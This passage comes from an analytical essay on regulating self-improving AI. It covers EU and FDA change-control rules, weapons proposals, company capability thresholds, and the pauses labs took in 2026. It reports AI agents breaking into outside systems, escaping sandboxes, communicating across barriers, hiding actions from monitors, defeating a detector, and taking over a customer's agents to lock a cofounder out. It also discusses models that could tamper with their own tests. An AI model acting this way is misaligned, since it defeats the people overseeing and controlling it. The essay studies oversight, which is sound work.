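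This is close to the FDA's method but looser in two respects. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define the planned changes. A provider might write that weekly updates will keep error rates within certain limits, or merely that the system will improve with experience, and only the first statement gives anyone something to check. By contrast, the guiding principles that the FDA, Health Canada and MHRA published in *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2023) call for clearly defined and verifiable changes. (The MHRA is the UK's medical regulator.)

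The other difference is who approves the plan. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. A company can therefore write and approve its own plan, then let its system change within it. Authorities can intervene later, but nobody independent has to agree to the boundaries before the learning begins, which seems to me the weakest point of the arrangement.

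Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that a learning system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. In the credit example, the system receives no data on whether the people it rejected would have repaid. If it wrongly rejects applicants from one district, its new training data will contain few successful loans from there and nothing to correct the mistake. The provider could counter this by approving a small random sample of applicants whom the system would have rejected. Testing alone might not reveal the problem, since the test data could have the same gap.

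None of these duties yet binds providers of high-risk systems. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Makers of medical devices must also follow the EU's older device law, which has no explicit provision for self-learning algorithms, according to *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*. Any significant change to an algorithm requires a new assessment under that law, and some manufacturers will probably lock their models as a result, according to the article. The AI Act defines significant changes differently, so a plan that satisfies it may not satisfy the device law. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind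 chatbots.

### Weapons that learn

China has proposed the most direct international restriction on self-modifying weapons. In 2022 it named five characteristics of autonomous weapons that states should ban. One is "evolution", meaning that the device learns on its own from its surroundings and expands its functions and abilities beyond what people expected. The others are that the weapon is lethal, that it operates without human intervention throughout its task, that nobody can stop it once it has started, and that it kills indiscriminately.

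The proposal is narrower than it sounds because the ban applies only to weapons that meet all five criteria. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, makes this criticism and says the framing leaves considerable scope for autonomy. A drone that rewrote its own targeting software in flight would escape the ban as long as its operators could call it back, and would fall under China's second tier, which requires "appropriate" human involvement. Few armies would want a weapon that they cannot stop and that kills regardless of the target, so the ban's supporters would give up very little.

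It would also be difficult to decide when learning has exceeded human expectations unless someone had written them down. An FDA plan specifies in advance what the device should become, so an inspector can compare the result with the plan. China's proposal has no equivalent, so a government could always claim afterwards that it had expected whatever its weapon learned.

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The prohibition would apply to any autonomous weapon with such effects, even one that does not change after deployment. It does not forbid learning as such, but a weapon that changes in the field would have great difficulty meeting the standard. A commander has to judge before an attack whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians, and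 that judgement is of little use if the weapon might behave differently by the time it arrives.

States discuss such proposals in a group of governmental experts under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. By 18 December 2025 the group had provisionally agreed on some wording, but none of it would be final until the whole text was agreed. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. This covers both frozen and learning systems, because it depends on what the weapon does by itself. The opening words of the characterisation were still in square brackets, which mark unsettled text.

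In November 2025, 44 signatories presented a joint paper by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) to the convention's members. The signatories included France, Germany and Pakistan, but not the US, Russia, China or India. The convention's members decide by consensus, so support from most of them is not enough to produce a rule.

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires new testing if a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. The organisation that wants to use the weapon does this testing, and no outsider checks the result.

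### Whether advance approval could work for frontier models

| Field | How the rules treat self-modification | What the developer must do first | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (US) | Pre-approve listed changes and re-examine other significant ones | Get the FDA to authorise a plan, then test every change as the plan requires | Specific law since 2022, with non-binding guidance |
| Aviation (US and EU) | Offer no accepted route for learning in service and re-examine new versions | Finish training before approval | Agency roadmap and guidance |
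| High-risk systems (EU AI Act) | Exempt changes planned in advance and re-examine other substantial ones | Document the planned changes and control feedback loops | Law adopted, duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| Weapons | No agreed international rule | Retest after changes, under US policy | Draft text at the UN and national policy |

Only the medical and EU rules allow bounded changes to be approved in advance, and only in medicine has this method been used in practice with a regulator involved. Even there, the clearest example is an update to a locked device, and there is little practical experience with systems that change themselves.

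The method would suit some commercial AI products fairly well, such as Cursor's frequently retrained coding model, which does one kind of job and has automated tests. A plan could specify what data the updates may use, which tests each version must pass and when the company must return to an earlier version. It could also require a comparison with the version that outsiders first examined, as the FDA does, so that the model could not drift far from it through small changes. Cursor already does much of this voluntarily. An approval regime would add an outsider who agrees to the tests beforehand and can refuse approval. But a plan written before anyone knew of the model's trick with invalid tool calls might well have missed it.

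The method suits frontier models much less well. A device manufacturer can list its planned changes because the device has one purpose, such as finding misplaced tubes. A frontier developer wants its next model to be better at nearly everything, and often doesn't know what the model will be able to do until training is over. A plan that listed only narrow improvements would exclude almost every new model, while one that allowed general improvement would exclude nothing. The FDA's approach to unexpected abilities would also need to change. With a medical device, it may be enough to review an ability when the manufacturer wants to advertise it. But a model that has become good at designing weapons is dangerous whether or not its developer advertises the ability, so the review would have to start when the ability is discovered.

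Advance approval also relies on tests that the system cannot influence. The FDA asks manufacturers to keep test data separate from training data, mainly so that a model does not score well because it has already seen the answers. A model that helps build its successor could affect the tests in more ways, for example by writing the code that runs them. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that defeated its detector did something similar on a small scale. An outside body would at least have to hold the tests and run them itself.

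Approving steps in the research process might be more practical than approving changes in the resulting model. A plan could allow AI agents to speed up training code or filter data, but forbid them to edit safety tests, alter training rewards or start a large training run without a person's approval. An inspector could use access logs to check compliance, and a developer could follow the rules without predicting what the next model will be able to do. The FDA's third part, the impact assessment, would still be largely undone, because many permitted changes can add up to a much faster research loop and nobody has a reliable method for estimating their combined effect in advance.

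The FDA authorises devices before sale, and the AI Act's conformity assessment comes before a system reaches the market. Approval of self-modifying AI would also have to come earlier, before training or internal use, because models help to build their successors inside the company before any sale.

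## Company thresholds for AI that does AI research

Some developers of frontier models have written their own rules for the period before release. Most of these rules rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. Each threshold needs a definition of the ability, a test for it, someone to decide whether a model has reached the threshold, and a response fixed in advance.

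Anthropic's 2025 policy included a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed it. If it had, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks of the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and explain how it had reduced them. In February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Anthropic acknowledged in its log of policy changes that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The test was the weak part of the policy, because an exercise of a few hours cannot establish whether a model could do a research job for a year.

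### The thresholds at three companies

Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 and has amended it several times since. Zinner (2026) quotes the version that took effect in July in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. OpenAI set its thresholds in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which tracks "AI self-improvement" alongside cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two levels for AI research.

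| Threshold | What has to happen | What it triggers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | A model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI helps to double the pace of progress | More monitoring, security work, alignment testing and reporting | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Stronger security controls | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
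| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent exists, or a new model generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The same |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Tighter security, and a written safety case before release or large-scale internal use | Google's internal governance bodies |
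| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | The same, with stricter security | The same |

Only OpenAI's Critical level comes with an instruction to stop. The halt is a stopgap because, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company had not yet worked out what safeguards that level should require.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the fivefold speedup threshold would trigger a halt too late. OpenAI would have to act only after "several months" of research at that speed, and seven months would produce almost three years' worth of progress at the old pace. The paper also objects that OpenAI never defines a generational improvement, and that self-improvement was the only tracked category without outside evaluators in the GPT-5.5 system card, the report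 on the model's tests that OpenAI published with it. It proposes a halt once an independent body finds that models can complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person two months. This threshold would be clearer, but somebody would have to build and grade test tasks that take months. The objection about delay is persuasive only for the speed measure, because OpenAI could also declare the level reached as soon as it had a superhuman research agent.

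OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to severe risks. OpenAI was still applying the framework that August, when *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since revised the levels for self-improvement.

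Some developers have set no threshold for automated AI research. Meta's February 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not automated AI research. The August 2025 framework from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, addressed loss of control by testing models for traits such as dishonesty, but it also had no threshold for AI research. Companies revise these documents often, so either company may have added one since.

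### Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. The company pledged to pause development if it could not provide those safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies instead on published safety goals and on risk reports covering all the company's deployed models.

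One of Anthropic's reasons, according to AINews, was growing uncertainty about when a model crosses a dangerous threshold, which fits the company's difficulties with Opus 4.6. Anthropic also cited competition, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models.

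The competition argument has some force, but the new policy drops the promise to pause where it would matter most, when several companies are level and each is under the greatest pressure to skimp on safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but any company has that freedom, and outsiders can't hold Anthropic to it as they could to a pledge. Amodei has also promised to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Amodei has not explained why he thinks he would recognise that point and then stop.

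Much therefore depends on the quality of the risk reports. METR reviewed the first report's treatment of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought offered little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose Anthropic's directors, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the company's choice of reviewers. This gives outsiders more say over the evidence, but the company still decides what to do about it.

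### What counts as doubling the pace

The February version defined one of its thresholds as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the progress of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress. Under the July version, the pace has doubled when a single year brings the progress that would otherwise have taken two. As Zinner explains, the policy adds several conditions:

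- The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or compute.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.
- Anthropic must either observe such a doubling or expect one.

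Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index of ability, 12 a year in their best extended period, and now gain 24. The threshold is not met if the whole increase came from buying far more computing power than usual, or from a one-off discovery that nobody expects to lead to more. It is probably met if AI agents account for a large part of the increase and each new model strengthens them. The policy does not require AI to have caused the whole doubling, and "substantial" leaves considerable room for judgement.

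Whether a threshold measures progress or productivity matters a great deal. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code as before to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output by the second quarter of 2026. His calculation assumes that the code was as good and as concise as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with his modelling. If he is right, Anthropic would have crossed a threshold based on productivity by the summer.

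Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling productivity. She treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic improvements that get more out of each unit of compute. If each used to contribute half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this speedup in algorithmic improvement.

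Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and compute for experiments are equally important, so that

*R* ∝ √(*L* × *E*),

where *R* is the rate at which algorithms improve, *L* is research labour and *E* is compute for experiments. If *E* stays on its old path, *L* must rise fourfold to double *R* and ninefold to triple it. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the speedup has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate is that AI would now have to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. The result depends heavily on her assumption that labour and compute matter equally.

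The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive. This agrees with Cotra's estimate, but it is weaker support than it appears because the figure comes largely from informal polls on the company's chat system. METR considered the answers very weak evidence.

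### METR's measurement

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". METR reviewed the unredacted report and calculated that its private figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

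In September, Anthropic still held that it had not reached the threshold. The Claude Opus 5.5 system card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This was weak evidence that the company was still safely below the threshold, because "at least 1.5" is compatible with a true figure of 2.

METR carried out a larger investigation between 12 August and 29 October. Its researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 key staff. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

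The Straits Times later summarised the finding as Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This summary covers both the pace of improvement and its cause, and METR is less certain about the cause. To estimate the pace, METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR judged that the pace had about doubled, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

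METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. It estimated that AI accounted for around 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considered that number very uncertain. Simply taking 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Researchers told METR that AI mostly assisted them and seldom made fully autonomous contributions.

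METR's 1.9 and Anthropic's twofold threshold look directly comparable, but they differ in several ways:

| | Anthropic's threshold | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| What has to improve | Capabilities overall | Scores on well-specified tasks |
| Baseline | The expected pace without much help from AI, and the fastest extended pace observed without it | The pace before October 2025 |
| Role of AI | Plausibly a substantial part of the doubling | Probably the majority of today's acceleration |
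| Timing | Observed or expected | Observed, including in unreleased models |

Some of these differences make the threshold harder to meet than METR's figure suggests. Performance on easily graded tasks may improve faster than general ability, and METR acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate any comparison with it. But the policy is less demanding about causes and lets Anthropic count progress it only expects. METR, though not confident, also saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself and had not seen the unredacted report, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her reading is reasonable, but the confidence interval extends well below 2, so the estimate alone would not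 establish it.

The measured speedup also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had put it at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has proposed measuring pace by how well models predict text during pretraining.

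Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat, he argued that explaining the speedup would give competitors "a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a reasonable concern, but without the evidence the public has to trust METR's judgement on what caused the acceleration, which matters most for the threshold.

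### Anthropic declares the threshold met

Anthropic has since declared, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, that it has met the threshold. Zinner, whose newsletter article has an AI co-author, found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. On 2 November Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amendment filed on 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It did not base this conclusion on what it had observed in current models.

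The day before that amendment, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. Anthropic did not think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff. This is compatible with the prospectus, because the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about the pace of the whole research programme.

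A good reason to let expectations count is that test scores show progress has sped up only after the research behind them is finished. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. But a forecast is harder to check than a test score, and Anthropic had METR leave its forecasts for future models out of the public report. Anthropic also did not explain in the prospectus which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

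Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. Under the policy, the company is to record critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". Anthropic also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' goals, and internal testing meant to find more ways around its safeguards than its paid outside testers do. It is to describe its progress in risk reports, subject to outside review. When Anthropic declared the threshold met, it was still "evaluating the implications". The policy separately lists more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

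## What laboratories held back in 2026 and how they announced it

Anthropic and OpenAI both held work back in 2026, although Anthropic's threshold did not require it to stop anything. They interrupted training, postponed a training run and withheld finished models from the public. The reason was usually a security problem, such as agents that had broken into other organisations' computers or the risk that someone would steal a model's weights. Of these steps, only Anthropic's 14-day rule had the stated purpose of slowing self-improvement.

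### OpenAI's summer pause

In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on jobs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided job by job what could resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks during the same period. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, and used smaller runs in the meantime to study how the models behaved and test its safeguards.

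OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended. The company gave no starting date, but the pause must have begun by about 4 August. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued. In September, OpenAI wrote that the pause "did not halt all research" and presented the episode as proof that it would slow or stop work on systems it could not safeguard.

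OpenAI put no figure on what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, an estimate that excludes lost training time. The new monitoring may matter more in the long run than the two-week pause, because it makes every later run it covers more expensive. It applies to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, one of OpenAI's existing models, and takes up roughly 20% of the computing power it monitors.

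More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. Some people in the industry saw the two companies' training pauses as a direct result of the letter (Fortune, 2026). The letter may have made pausing easier, but OpenAI also had to repair insecure research systems and would probably have had to interrupt some training anyway.

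### OpenAI's September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at about 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. If that is correct, OpenAI waited more than two weeks before the pause, but the date may be a slip for 20 September.

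OpenAI used the pause to have teams of its own agents try to break out of their closed environments, and they succeeded. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, including one in Brotli, a compression tool that many web programs use. They also moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI fixed what the agents had found and barred internet access for frontier training. It says that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a much narrower claim than that no route exists.

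The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced the end of the pause only on 23 October. For the previous 22 days, twice the length of the pause, anyone relying on OpenAI's public statements would have thought training was still stopped. Outsiders had also not confirmed that the underlying problem was gone. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published new weaknesses found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told both groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

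The September pause interrupted self-improvement more thoroughly than the August one, although that was not its purpose. OpenAI stopped internal use of its frontier models as well as training, so for 11 days its researchers must have done most of their work without their best agents, apart from the agents that tested the defences. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI cited the pause on 30 November as a safety decision that put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it made without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

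During that pause, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates this to 28 September and says that OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. In November it released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, as Mowshowitz noted in his weekly newsletter. So a newer version replaced 6.1, and the hold never formally ended.

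It is hard to judge whether 6.2 still had the fault. Mowshowitz quotes a complaint from Sy Campos, whose company was building a security product, that an Astra 6.2 agent had taken over the company's group of agents, frozen the lead agent and locked a cofounder out of his main way of controlling them. One complaint is little evidence of how often this happens. But the reported behaviour is the kind that had kept 6.1 from the public, and customers would have learned more from a published test that 6.2 had to pass.

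### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic's longest hold was on Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding software vulnerabilities. The software blog Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The hold limited what hackers could do with Mythos and cost Anthropic sales, but the company could still use the model in its own research, including to help build later models.

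In the summer Anthropic's models also got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after an error left the testing environment connected to the internet. Anthropic then suspended certain cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. These environments are simulated workplaces in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. Anthropic said on 31 August that the pause lasted several weeks. The pause was narrow, since a developer uses many environments and can continue training in the safer ones.

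The remaining steps became widely known through Amodei's essay of 30 November. The largest is a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining Anthropic's next frontier model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security work by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He considers six weeks substantial because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart.

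Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is using the delay to work on security and safety. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is now moving over 100 more, including some senior leaders. These moves probably also slow the next model for as long as those people are not doing capability work.

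Anthropic also now assesses significant advances in its algorithms before using them in training, checking whether they are safe and whether people can still monitor the resulting models. This check has received little attention, but it means that if an AI agent discovers a better training method, somebody has to examine the method before it is used to train the next model. The check's effect depends largely on what counts as "significant", because many small improvements could add up to a large one without any of them being assessed.

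Amodei disclosed two further restraints. Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, and it has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, improve. He wrote that the setbacks had led to "costly delays", as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Scripps News also notes that Anthropic had kept updating Mythos and Fable, its most capable products. Version 5.2 of both came out on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. The pause therefore applies to some newer models, and the public can't tell which ones or how long they have been ready.

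The hold on general release made the headlines, but the internal delay is the restraint that matters for self-improvement, because a model starts helping with its successor when staff start using it. Amodei describes all this as slowing down rather than pausing AI development, which he still calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

### The 14-day rule

The 14-day wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", in the wording Häggström quotes. It covers only capability research, meaning work on making future models more capable. Anthropic can use the new model for alignment, security and other safety work from the first day, and can keep using the models it already had for capability research during the wait.

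Anthropic adopted the waiting period "as an experiment". Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Amodei describes his voluntary steps in general as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Amodei may lengthen the wait over time. He argues that even a short wait keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, and he would like the law to require 60 to 90 days.

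Three parts of the wording leave room for interpretation:

- "The frontier" could mean the best model in the industry or the best that Anthropic has made. If a competitor is ahead, a new Claude might be much better than every earlier Claude without advancing the industry's frontier. On the first reading the rule would not cover it.
- The 14 days start after training, but developers usually have working versions of a model before they finish training it. The rule does not expressly keep an early version out of capability research.
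- The purpose of the research decides whether it is exempt. Suppose an agent finds a way to run safety experiments in half the time. The same code might also halve the time for ordinary training experiments, and Anthropic would have to decide whether its capability teams may use it.

Tech Trenches objects that the company decides for itself what counts as safety work and what counts as capability work. Amodei's essay suggests that an outside evaluator could judge this, but it does not commit anyone to check the 14 days, log which jobs used the new model, or publish the log.

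How much does the rule slow things down? Häggström makes a deliberately generous estimate. He supposes that it takes six more generations of Claude to reach a model that Anthropic can no longer stop, and that no progress at all happens during each wait. Six waits of 14 days would then gain 84 days. But progress does continue, because researchers still have the previous model. Let *s* be the speed of capability research with the new model divided by its speed with the old one. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do what would take them 14/*s* days with the new one. The delay per generation is therefore

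*d* = 14 × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

As a hypothetical example, if a new model makes research 20% faster than the last one did, *s* is 1.2 and the rule delays research by a little over two days. Over Häggström's six generations that comes to 14 days, not 84. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the delay would be seven days per generation, and it can never exceed 14. So the rule has very little effect when models improve gradually, and more when one suddenly makes research much faster, which is also when a delay would be most useful. The formula leaves out any gain from inspecting a model before it works on its successor. For example, if someone inspects the model during those two weeks, that might be enough time to notice that it writes faulty code on purpose.

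### Limits on customers who do AI research

Anthropic had also restricted other people's use of its models for AI research, if Jeremy Howard's account is accurate. Howard, a cofounder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, complained in a June 2026 post (reproduced in Willison 2026) that Anthropic was allowing itself to use its top model for frontier AI research and had "said they'll sabotage others who try".

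"Sabotage" is Howard's word, and he does not quote Anthropic's. It could mean that the model refuses such requests, gives deliberately worse answers, or hinders the work in some other way. The difference matters to customers, who would notice a refusal but might rely on a bad answer for weeks. Howard also does not specify which customers or kinds of research the restriction covered, and it is unclear whether Anthropic still applies it.

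He thinks the restriction is the wrong way round. If the laboratory with the best model may not use it for frontier research while everyone else can, he argues, the frontier does not advance, and the leader does not gain power over the others. This seems too quick to me. Competitors with access to the best model could use it to build a better one, and then the frontier would advance after all, with a different company in front. His other point is stronger. A developer that blocks its customers but not itself slows self-improvement everywhere except in the place where it is probably fastest. (Howard does not want to slow self-improvement at all. He wants to open it up to as many people as possible, and was criticising what he saw as an inconsistency.)

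The 14-day rule addresses a small part of this criticism because Anthropic itself has to wait, but it doesn't settle what customers may do afterwards.

### How few of the restraints targeted self-improvement

| Restraint | What stopped | What continued | Stated cause | Aimed at self-improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer pause | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | Smaller runs, other research, work on products | The Hugging Face break-in and signs of Astra's hacking ability | No |
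| OpenAI, September pause | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | Safety and security work, including tests by agents | A research model reached the internet | No, but it interrupted it |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Public rollout | Release of version 6.2 in November | Unauthorised behaviour | No |
| Anthropic, Mythos | General release | Anthropic could use the model itself | Skill at finding software vulnerabilities | No |
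| Anthropic, training environments | Higher-risk environments and some cybersecurity tests | Training in other environments | Models got into real systems during tests | No |
| Anthropic, pretraining delay | Start of pretraining for the next frontier model | Updates to existing products | Security of weights and alignment | Only indirectly |
| Anthropic, internal deployment | Full internal use of one frontier model | Use of earlier models | Safety and security, in general terms | Unclear |
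| Anthropic, release hold | General release of new frontier models | Sale of models already released | Misuse classifiers not good enough | No |
| Anthropic, 14-day rule | Capability research with a new frontier model | Safety work, and capability research with older models | To slow recursive self-improvement | Yes |

Only one of the nine restraints was explicitly aimed at self-improvement, and it is among the mildest. Under it, Anthropic's researchers will have to use the previous model for 14 days. If the new model is only 20% better for research, this is equivalent to losing about two days of work. OpenAI's researchers lost the use of their frontier models for 11 days in September. OpenAI therefore seems to have unintentionally slowed self-improvement more than Anthropic will, at least for one generation of models.

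The obvious weakness of indirect restraint is that it ends when the unrelated problem is solved. OpenAI restarted training once it had repaired its sandboxes, and the decision did not depend on whether its agents were contributing too much to their successors. The same will presumably be true of Anthropic's pretraining run. If the weights are secure by January and the alignment work has gone well, the company has no stated reason to wait longer, however much of the next model Claude has designed.

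### What an informative announcement contains

The timing of the announcements varied as much as their content:

| Restraint | Begun | Announced | Length | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer pause | By early August | 18 August | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | OpenAI, which has published data on its processors |
| OpenAI, September pause | About 20 September | Late September, and its end on 23 October | 11 days | OpenAI |
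| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | 28 September | Until version 6.2 replaced it | Anyone could see that the model was missing |
| Anthropic, Mythos | February | April | About four months | Anyone, once they knew of the model |
| Anthropic, training environments | Summer | 31 August | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, pretraining delay | November | 26 October and 30 November | At least six weeks | Anthropic |
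| Anthropic, internal deployment | No date given | 30 November | Open | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, release hold | No date given | 30 November | Until the classifiers improve | Anyone, but only for models they know of |
| Anthropic, 14-day rule | 30 November | 30 November | 14 days for each model | Anthropic |

The public can see whether a company has released a product, but not whether it has held off on a training run. Outside evaluators working inside the companies might be able to verify that, and Anthropic has begun to let some in. But Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not granted the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

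These cases suggest that an announcement has to answer five questions before an outsider can learn much from it:

1. What would the company have done otherwise, and when? This is the baseline. A delay means little without the original date.
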